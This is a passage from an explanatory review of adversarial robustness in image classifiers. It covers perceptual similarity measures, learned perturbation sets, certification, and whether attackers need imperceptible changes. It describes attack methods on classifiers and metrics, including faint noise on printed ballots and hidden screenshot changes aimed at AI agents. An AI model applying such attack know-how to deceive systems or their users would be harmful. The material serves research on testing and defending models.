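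They tested the measure using the earlier experiment with identical and altered pairs. Participants saw the two images for a second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second. They gave about 14,000 answers, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. It did better than SSIM and ℓ2, and even an untrained network gave a better measure than ℓ2.

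That correlation is between averages, one for each attack and strength. It shows that LPIPS ranks kinds of attack well, but it is weaker evidence that LPIPS judges single images well, which matters more when an attacker can choose the image. The pairs also came only from ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of the ImageNet classes, so the study did not calibrate the limit of 0.5 that the team used on CIFAR-10.

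Searching within an LPIPS limit is harder than within a norm limit. The permitted set is not convex, and a program can only approximate the return to it after a step that goes too far. The team's strongest attack therefore allows temporary violations. It maximises

(highest wrong score − true label's score) − λ × max(0, d − ε),

where d is the LPIPS distance. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows steadily outside it, and the attack adjusts λ until it finds a permitted counterexample. The same idea, in a faster version, serves for adversarial training.

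The table gives accuracies on ImageNet-100. The column for all five attacks counts only the images that the network classifies correctly under every attack, including a fifth that alters an image's JPEG compression data.

| Trained against | Unchanged | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All five | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
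| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Spatial | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Networks trained against one narrow set of image changes mostly fail against the others. The network trained with LPIPS was not trained on any of the five attacks, yet it classified 32.5% of the images correctly under every one, more than twice the next best result. However, its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 16.5 percentage points.

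The results in the last column, where LPIPS itself limits the attacks, are less encouraging. The best ImageNet-100 network classified 2.4% of images correctly, and the best CIFAR-10 network 9.8%. These figures would understate the networks' robustness if some of the attacked images no longer showed the original object. The LPIPS formula doesn't use labels, so it doesn't guarantee that such images are excluded.

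### Fooling the measure, and certifying it

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so it can also be fooled by adversarial examples. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that attacks work on both LPIPS and DreamSim, a newer measure that combines three large vision models tuned to match human judgments of similarity.

An inaccurate similarity measure causes the same errors as a badly chosen radius. The specification covers plainly visible changes that the measure assigns a small distance, and omits invisible changes that it assigns a large one. A real attacker also does not have to keep changes within a limit set by the measure.

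Researchers have tried to make the similarity measures robust. R-LPIPS uses adversarial training on people's judgments of which of two distorted pictures was closer to an original. The 2025 work starts from robust versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reports the best resistance to attack among such measures. These results are empirical, so a stronger attack could overturn them.

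LipSim goes further and offers a guarantee. It trains a new network to imitate DreamSim, using a design whose output can never change by more than the ℓ2 size of the change to its input. Suppose the measure is the Euclidean distance between the network's outputs for two images, and the images are 0.60 apart when the limit is 0.50. To bring the second image within the limit, an attacker must change it by an ℓ2 size of at least 0.10. The guarantee is therefore still stated in pixel distance, which the learned measure was supposed to replace.

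To prove that a classifier meets a specification based on a learned measure, a verifier generally has to analyse the measuring network and the classifier together. The proof is easy if the classifier's scores are weighted sums of the same outputs that define the distance. The rule for linear classifiers then applies to those outputs, so the true label's lead over another label shrinks by at most ε times the length of the difference between their weight vectors. But the classifier's own outputs would then define the test it has to pass, which is also a weakness of Geng and colleagues' activation patterns. If the network gives a sloth and a race car nearly the same outputs, the two images are nearly identical under the measure.

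In practice, learned measures often supplement pixel distance rather than replace it. Shirian and colleagues, for example, set every limit in their 2026 study of ℓ1 attacks with pixel norms and reported LPIPS and a similar measure, DISTS, only as supporting measurements.

### Learning the set from examples

Some harmless changes, such as fog or evening light, are easy to photograph or simulate and very hard to describe with a formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images, each consisting of an original and a changed version. They train a generator g that takes the original x and a short list of numbers z and produces a changed image. The perturbation set is then

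S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

The limit applies to z instead of the pixels. For example, a hand-made fog generator could blend every pixel value with a light grey of 0.8, so that x′ = (1 − z)x + 0.8z. At z = 0.3, a dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.38. That is a change of about 46/255, far beyond 8/255, but a single number controls the whole picture and the set contains no noise.

Wong and Kolter's generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one network takes both images of a pair and produces a z, another takes only the original and predicts which values of z are likely, and a third reconstructs the changed image. Wong and Kolter say that a learned set should contain a close approximation of every real changed image, and that a random draw from it should have a good chance of producing such images. They prove that successful training guarantees both properties, up to errors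 that shrink as training improves.

The first property alone is too easy to meet, since the set of all possible images satisfies it perfectly. The second penalizes very large sets because they spread the probability thinly. But it applies only on average, and an attacker looks for the most unusual image in the set. Neither property measures whether a person would still give the generated image its original label.

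For CIFAR-10, they learned a set from 12 kinds of blur, bad weather and digital distortion, all at the highest severity. The radii below are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the sizes of z for real distorted images.

| Training | Unchanged | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the distorted images | 90.6% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
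| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit | 89.7% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The network trained on the learned set kept almost all its ordinary accuracy. It correctly classified 89.9% of images with three kinds of distortion that Wong and Kolter had left out of training. They acknowledge that the comparison with the ℓ∞ network is uneven, because that network's designers had a different aim.

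Existing tools are easy to adapt. An attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to z, and randomized smoothing adds noise to z instead of the pixels, so the certified radius also applies to z. The certificate covers every image that the generator can produce within that radius but no others, so it excludes real fog that the generator imitates badly.

### Measuring progress towards another class

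All the measures so far capture how different two images are. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, a 2025 conference paper, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues instead measure how far a change moves an image towards another class. They call a direction of change unsafe if going far enough along it alters the true label.

The ideal version of the measure assumes that the true label of every possible image is known. For each unsafe direction, it divides the distance that a change δ moves the image in that direction by the distance at which the label first changes. The largest of these ratios is the threat. A change that alters the label goes past the boundary in its own direction, so its threat is above 1. Limiting the threat to 1 therefore excludes every change that alters the label, so a perfect classifier always meets the specification.

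Nobody has those labels, so the practical version uses training images. For an image x, it takes 50 representative images from every other class, chosen to cover the variety within the class rather than for their closeness to x. Each representative r gives one unsafe direction, u = (r − x) / ‖r − x‖₂. The threat is

the largest value over all r of max(δ · u, 0) / (½ × ‖r − x‖₂),

where δ · u is the distance that the change travels towards r. A threat of 1 means that the change goes halfway to some representative, and a threat of 2 means that it goes all the way.

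In the two-pixel example, let x be (0.6, 0.4) and suppose another class has one representative, at (0.9, 0). This representative is 0.5 away from x in the direction (0.6, −0.8), so the formula divides by 0.25. It gives very different values to three changes that all have ℓ∞ size 0.2.

| Change | Distance towards the other class | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.2) | 0.28 | 1.12 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.04 | 0.16 |
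| (−0.2, 0.2) | −0.28 | 0 |

Dividing by the distance to each representative also allows larger changes to an image that resembles nothing else than to an image with a close neighbour in another class. The factor of one half is a guess about where the label changes along the line to a representative, and Muthukumar and colleagues call it a heuristic.

The threat measure was tested on 5,000 ImageNet photographs altered by 30 kinds of distortion at five strengths, all treated as harmless. These distortions were compared with the change from one photograph to another of a different class. Under ℓ∞, many of the harmless distortions were as large as the changes between classes. The threat measure and DreamSim both separated most of the harmless distortions from the changes between classes, and the threat measure did so without a pretrained vision model.

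The separation depends on where the threshold is set. They set it at 1, roughly half the average threat of the label-changing edits, did the same for the other measures, and admit that this is coarse. They compare four changes to a photograph of a rose hip, all with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Replacing the fruit with another class has a threat of 3.16, noise 0.82 and altered colour saturation 0.38. Motion blur has a threat of 1.30, which exceeds the threshold even though the fruit is still recognisable. Severe weather effects and digital distortions also exceed it, although these can hide most of the picture.

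The noise example also shows that a change with a low threat can still be easy to see. The measure is meant to capture whether a change preserves the label, and it doesn't show whether people can detect the change.

The practical version also loses the ideal version's guarantee. A 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, and 999 other classes with 50 representatives each give 49,950 unsafe directions, so at least 100,578 independent directions are at right angles to all of them. A change in those directions has zero threat, however large it is. Most such changes probably look like noise, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they keep the label.

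In return, the set is easy to work with. Each representative contributes one linear inequality, so the set is convex. If an attack overshoots, scaling down the whole change brings it back inside. A verifier that accepts linear constraints could in principle use the set directly, with only 450 inequalities for CIFAR-10.

Muthukumar and colleagues used the measure to retest six robust ImageNet classifiers, allowing only changes within both an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and a limit on the threat. Adding the threat limit raised robust accuracy from 25% to 32% for the best classifier and from 4% to 17% for the lowest-ranked one. They take this as a sign that the threat limit removes unsafe changes.

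That conclusion is doubtful for two reasons. First, their formula uses the same number, 16/255, for both limits, so a change may go only about 3% of the way to any representative. Images outside so tight a limit may still have their original label, and removing permitted images can only raise true robust accuracy. Second, they ran the attack under the ℓ∞ limit and moved the results into the smaller set afterwards. Shirian and colleagues found that an attack could retain up to 88 percentage points more of its success if it respected an added limit throughout than if its results were clipped at the end. Muthukumar and colleagues themselves say that adapted attacks often give lower and more accurate figures.

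### Why no distance can be perfect

As mentioned earlier, Tramèr and colleagues' Lemma 4 shows that a distance aligned with the labelling oracle is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. The ideal threat measure therefore needs labels that nobody has.

Given an aligned distance, we can build a perfect classifier by storing one correctly labelled example of each class and giving every new image the label of the closest example. If the new image shows a sloth, alignment guarantees that the sloth example is the closest, so the label is right. For CIFAR-10, ten stored images would be enough. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define an aligned distance that is 0 when the classifier gives two images the same label and 1 when it does not.

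The lemma rules out a simple formula that separates all label-preserving changes from all label-changing ones, because anyone who had that formula could use it as the classifier. The lemma does not rule out a good measure of how visible a change is, because visual similarity is different from having the same label. For example, a photograph of a sloth in a tree looks more like the same photograph with a monkey painted over the sloth than like a picture of another sloth in another tree.

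The lemma also does not rule out a conservative measure, whose limit admits only harmless changes but excludes many others that are harmless too. For example, suppose people call a single pixel dark below 0.5 and bright above it. Ordinary distance is misaligned here because 0.4 is closer to the bright value 0.6 than to the dark value 0.1. But every value within 0.05 of 0.4 is dark, so any mistake the classifier makes in that range is a real fault. Passing the test in that range doesn't show whether the classifier is right at 0.1. A pixel at 0.49 would need a radius below 0.01, so a conservative limit must be small enough for the most ambiguous image it covers, or not apply to such images.

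Tramèr and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that pursuing robustness within norm limits may be a futile way to achieve robustness against arbitrary adversarial examples, partly because their MNIST networks became less responsive to real changes even when trained for small radii. This is a reason to be cautious about training towards a conservative limit, but the limit is still valid as a test, because a counterexample inside it is a mistake however the classifier was trained.

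Learned measures can help when combined with a norm limit. Requiring a changed image to satisfy both limits can only shrink the perturbation set, so even if an attack fools the LPIPS network, the set will not include any image that the norm limit excludes. However, the specification still leaves out invisible shifts, because they exceed the norm limit.

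## Is the requirement useful if attackers need not be imperceptible?

Every perturbation set described so far, whether defined by a pixel norm or a learned measure, assumes that the attacker is given an image and must stay close to it. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that real attackers rarely face this restriction. They found well over fifty papers on defences that assumed the restriction, and knew of none that used it to secure a real system.

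### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they are free to submit.

| Freedom | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given image with a change that nobody can detect | No compelling one found |
| Content-preserving change | A given image with any change that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
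| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to the people present | Someone banned from a building walks past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content | A spammer sends an advertisement as a picture |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

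The pirate has to show one particular match, but viewers want to see it and will put up with cropping or a thick border. The spammer can compose the advertisement from scratch, so there is no original image to stay close to. Nobody is watching the thief, so the thief's changes can be obvious. The guards don't know the banned person's face, so a disguise only has to look like somebody's face.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attack would fail unless the change was undetectable, and found no compelling case. Subtlety can help an attacker deny responsibility or delay discovery, but an attacker who cannot make an undetectable change can usually make a visible one or start from a different image.

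Papers on defences often gave the example of a stop sign altered so slightly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, whereas a subtle alteration requires expertise and may not fool the car's classifier. Wind knocks signs over too, so designers already have to make the car safe at junctions with missing signs. A classifier that resists subtle changes therefore helps them little, and it has a drawback if it misreads more ordinary signs.

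An attacker may not need to change the image at all. The attacker can submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The network with the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in the earlier table mislabels 46% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images, so this attack would take about two tries on average. Many defences make the attack easier because they raise the error rate on unchanged images.

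Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees with the others in a separate subsection. He argues that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, so developers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers are likely to appear.

The ImageNet-100 results from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* can illustrate this. The ordinary network classified 89.1% of unaltered images correctly and none under an ℓ∞ attack. The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 81.7% and 55.7%. If attackers send a share a of all images, the two networks are equally accurate when

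7.4 × (1 − a) = 55.7 × a,

which gives a ≈ 12%. If all mistakes cost the same, the training is worthwhile when attackers send more than 12% of the images. But the trained network scored only 3.7% under ℓ2 attacks. Against attackers who use those, it is worthwhile only if they send more than two-thirds of all images.

### The case for small-norm guarantees

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend research on certifying ℓp robustness but concede that its practical impact is unclear. Companies still deploy vulnerable classifiers, and few use certified defences.

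Proponents of the requirement argue that robustness to small changes is the minimum for using a classifier where security is critical. An attacker who can make visible changes can also make invisible ones, so a classifier that fails on invisible changes is not robust against attackers with more freedom either. The stop-sign argument does not refute this, because it shows only that small-norm robustness is not enough to protect the car. However, the requirement applies to the classifier, and a system can be secure even if its classifier is fragile. Gilmer and colleagues mention a phone that checks a depth map of the face as well as a picture.

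Certification also provides an assurance that attacks cannot. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that turned out to be less robust than their designers had reported. A proof does not depend on the skill of the attacker. Mangal and colleagues show that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who stays within the radius ε, given two conditions:

- Any two natural images with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart.
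- No change within ε alters the correct label of a natural image.

A certificate guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same under every permitted change. If that label is correct, it stays correct as long as the second condition holds, which is that permitted changes preserve the true label. This condition fails for MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, where people gave different labels to most of the digits that had been altered by hand. It is also doubtful for some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

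A classifier can also abstain unless it can certify the image it receives, as Leino and colleagues' classifier does. If an attacker has moved an image by at most ε, the original is within ε of the received image, so a certificate for the received image guarantees that the original would have got the same answer. Mangal and colleagues conclude that a certified image is not an adversarial example.

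Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the image. A one-pixel example shows how this can be true alongside Mangal and colleagues' conclusion. Suppose people see a pixel as dark below 0.5, but a faulty classifier labels it bright from 0.4 upwards. An attacker changes a pixel from 0.37 to 0.46. People still see it as dark, but the classifier now labels it bright, and can certify that label at a radius of 0.05 because it labels everything from 0.41 to 0.51 bright. The attacker moved the pixel by 0.09, which breaks the assumption behind Mangal and colleagues' conclusion, but someone who receives only the altered pixel cannot tell that it was changed.

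Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, so only trusted users should see them. They fear that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other protections, a problem they call "security theater". They accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement. They base their concern about operators on an analogy with privacy guarantees, not on a study of people who use certified classifiers.

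The methods can also carry over to other kinds of change. Similar proof techniques can work for rotations, for example, with a limit on the angle instead of the pixels. Kohli and colleagues call image perturbations "an excellent testbed" for methods of attack, training and proof in their 2019 DeepMind post. They had already applied adversarial testing to agents that learn by trial and error. A directed search found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find, if it found them at all. Some agents that matched average human performance at finding a goal in a maze failed completely in surprisingly simple mazes.

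According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended norm limits as a toy problem in 2014 and hoped that its solution would work elsewhere. By 2018 the best solutions amounted to training directly for the chosen limit, and the resulting networks did not seem to resist other kinds of attack. The toy problem has therefore been more useful for developing methods than for producing generally robust networks.

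### Does robustness carry over to other changes?

A certificate in one norm covers only a limited range of changes in another. For an image with d values, Cullen and colleagues show that an ℓp certificate of radius r covers ℓq changes up to

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r.

An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to 0.031, because an ℓ2 change can be concentrated in a single value. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.3/255.

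A network may resist more than its certificate covers, so researchers also test it directly against other kinds of attack. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) compares 48 networks trained against eight kinds of attack and reports that ℓ∞ training failed to protect against other attacks, while ℓ2 training did better. Researchers now often train for several norms at once. *S2O* (2026) reports a union accuracy, which counts an image only if the network withstands ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on it. This score cannot exceed the lowest of the three separate accuracies. One test in *S2O* uses an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ2 radius that an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 would cover.

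Gilmer and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with changes that people could see but that left the digits readable. The network had been trained for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and no one had yet broken it within that limit. When they changed only the background, leaving each digit and a narrow border around it intact, the network's accuracy was 0%. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle and position. This attack required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

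*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tests visible patches on ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 classifier labeled 60.85% of the images correctly with patches alone, but only 12.49% when the images also contained impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. These figures do not show whether small-norm training helps against patches, because they do not compare networks trained with and without it.

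The evidence on natural corruption is mixed. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier with an ordinary one. The table shows how the training changed the number of errors.

| Test images | Adversarial training | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 25% fewer errors | 65% fewer errors |
| Unaltered | 54% more errors | 28% more errors |
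| Naturally corrupted | 23% more errors | 14% more errors |

The trained classifiers did better than the ordinary one on some changes of style and texture, but worse on most types of corruption. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) tests classifiers on traffic signs in simulated bad weather. Training on modelled snow and rain consistently beat ordinary adversarial training and kept accuracy at about 75% in severe conditions. The study covers only one dataset and two kinds of weather.

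Training against small-norm changes can also make a classifier more robust to other changes. Mangal and colleagues cite two papers that found this. In Wong and Kolter's experiment with blur, weather and digital distortion, small-norm training helped, though less than training for the learned set did. When a developer knows which changes to expect, it is usually better to train and test for those.

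### When a person sees the same image

Subtlety matters when a person who could stop the attack sees the same image as the classifier. In their 2026 work on paper ballots, Kamal and colleagues consider an attacker who has compromised a ballot printer and adds faint noise to an empty bubble so that the classifier counts it as filled. The voter sees the ballot before the classifier does and would be alerted by a visibly filled bubble, so the attacker cannot simply print one.

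This is a better example of a subtle attacker than the stop sign, but the noise still doesn't have to be indistinguishable, only unsuspicious, as the expert panel described earlier assumed. People who later counted the paper by hand would also see an empty bubble and could notice the discrepancy.

Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 altered ballot bubbles to test four classifiers, none of which are used in US elections. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks worked best on the digital images, but after printing and scanning, the most effective attacks were ℓ1 or ℓ2, depending on the classifier. A requirement checked only on digital images, in the most popular norm, could therefore miss the attacks that work best on paper.

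Other systems could put a person in the voter's position. If an AI agent acts on screenshots while its user watches the same screen, an attacker has a reason to hide changes from the user. The attacker doesn't have that reason when the agent works unattended. In content moderation, whether an attacker needs to hide changes depends on who sees the image. Viewers of pirated content would accept obvious changes, but a user who can report a prohibited image might notice signs of tampering.

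The 2018 criticism therefore still applies to broad claims that robustness to small-norm changes makes a system secure. It is weaker when someone sees the input, would notice a cruder attack and can act on it.

### Three uses of the same requirement

To rely on the specification as a security guarantee, the defender needs a reason to believe that the attacker cannot exceed the radius or choose a more favourable starting image. The ballot case nearly meets the second condition, because the layout fixes what an empty bubble looks like. The first condition depends on what voters notice on paper, which a norm describes only roughly.

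The specification does not need a realistic attacker to be useful as a scientific test of how classifiers differ from human vision. If a change that people cannot see switches the classifier's answer, the classifier and people are responding to different things. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) applies this idea to networks that predict people's brain responses to images. Very small changes sharply shifted the predictions of ordinary networks, while those of adversarially trained networks were more stable. Results for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes had a correlation of 0.97, so the choice of norm mattered much less in this test than it does for security. Passing such a test is still weak evidence of human-like vision, since Reznik and Sipper found that robust classifiers draw category boundaries in different places from people.

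Engineers can use the specification as a regression test, which checks whether a new version of a program has broken something that used to work. Gilmer and colleagues note that a norm limit extends each known label to nearby images, so engineers can test many more inputs without having people label them. A fixed radius also gives every version of the classifier the same test. If robust accuracy falls from one version to the next, engineers have found a fault worth investigating, whether or not an attacker would exploit it. They also need other tests, because a classifier can become more accurate on attacked images but less accurate on unaltered photographs, as in the ImageNet comparison.

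Testing only the top label also misses some faults. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, report that changes within 8/255 can leave a vision-language model's answer intact while making its confidence misleading. A system that relies on confidence therefore needs a separate check.
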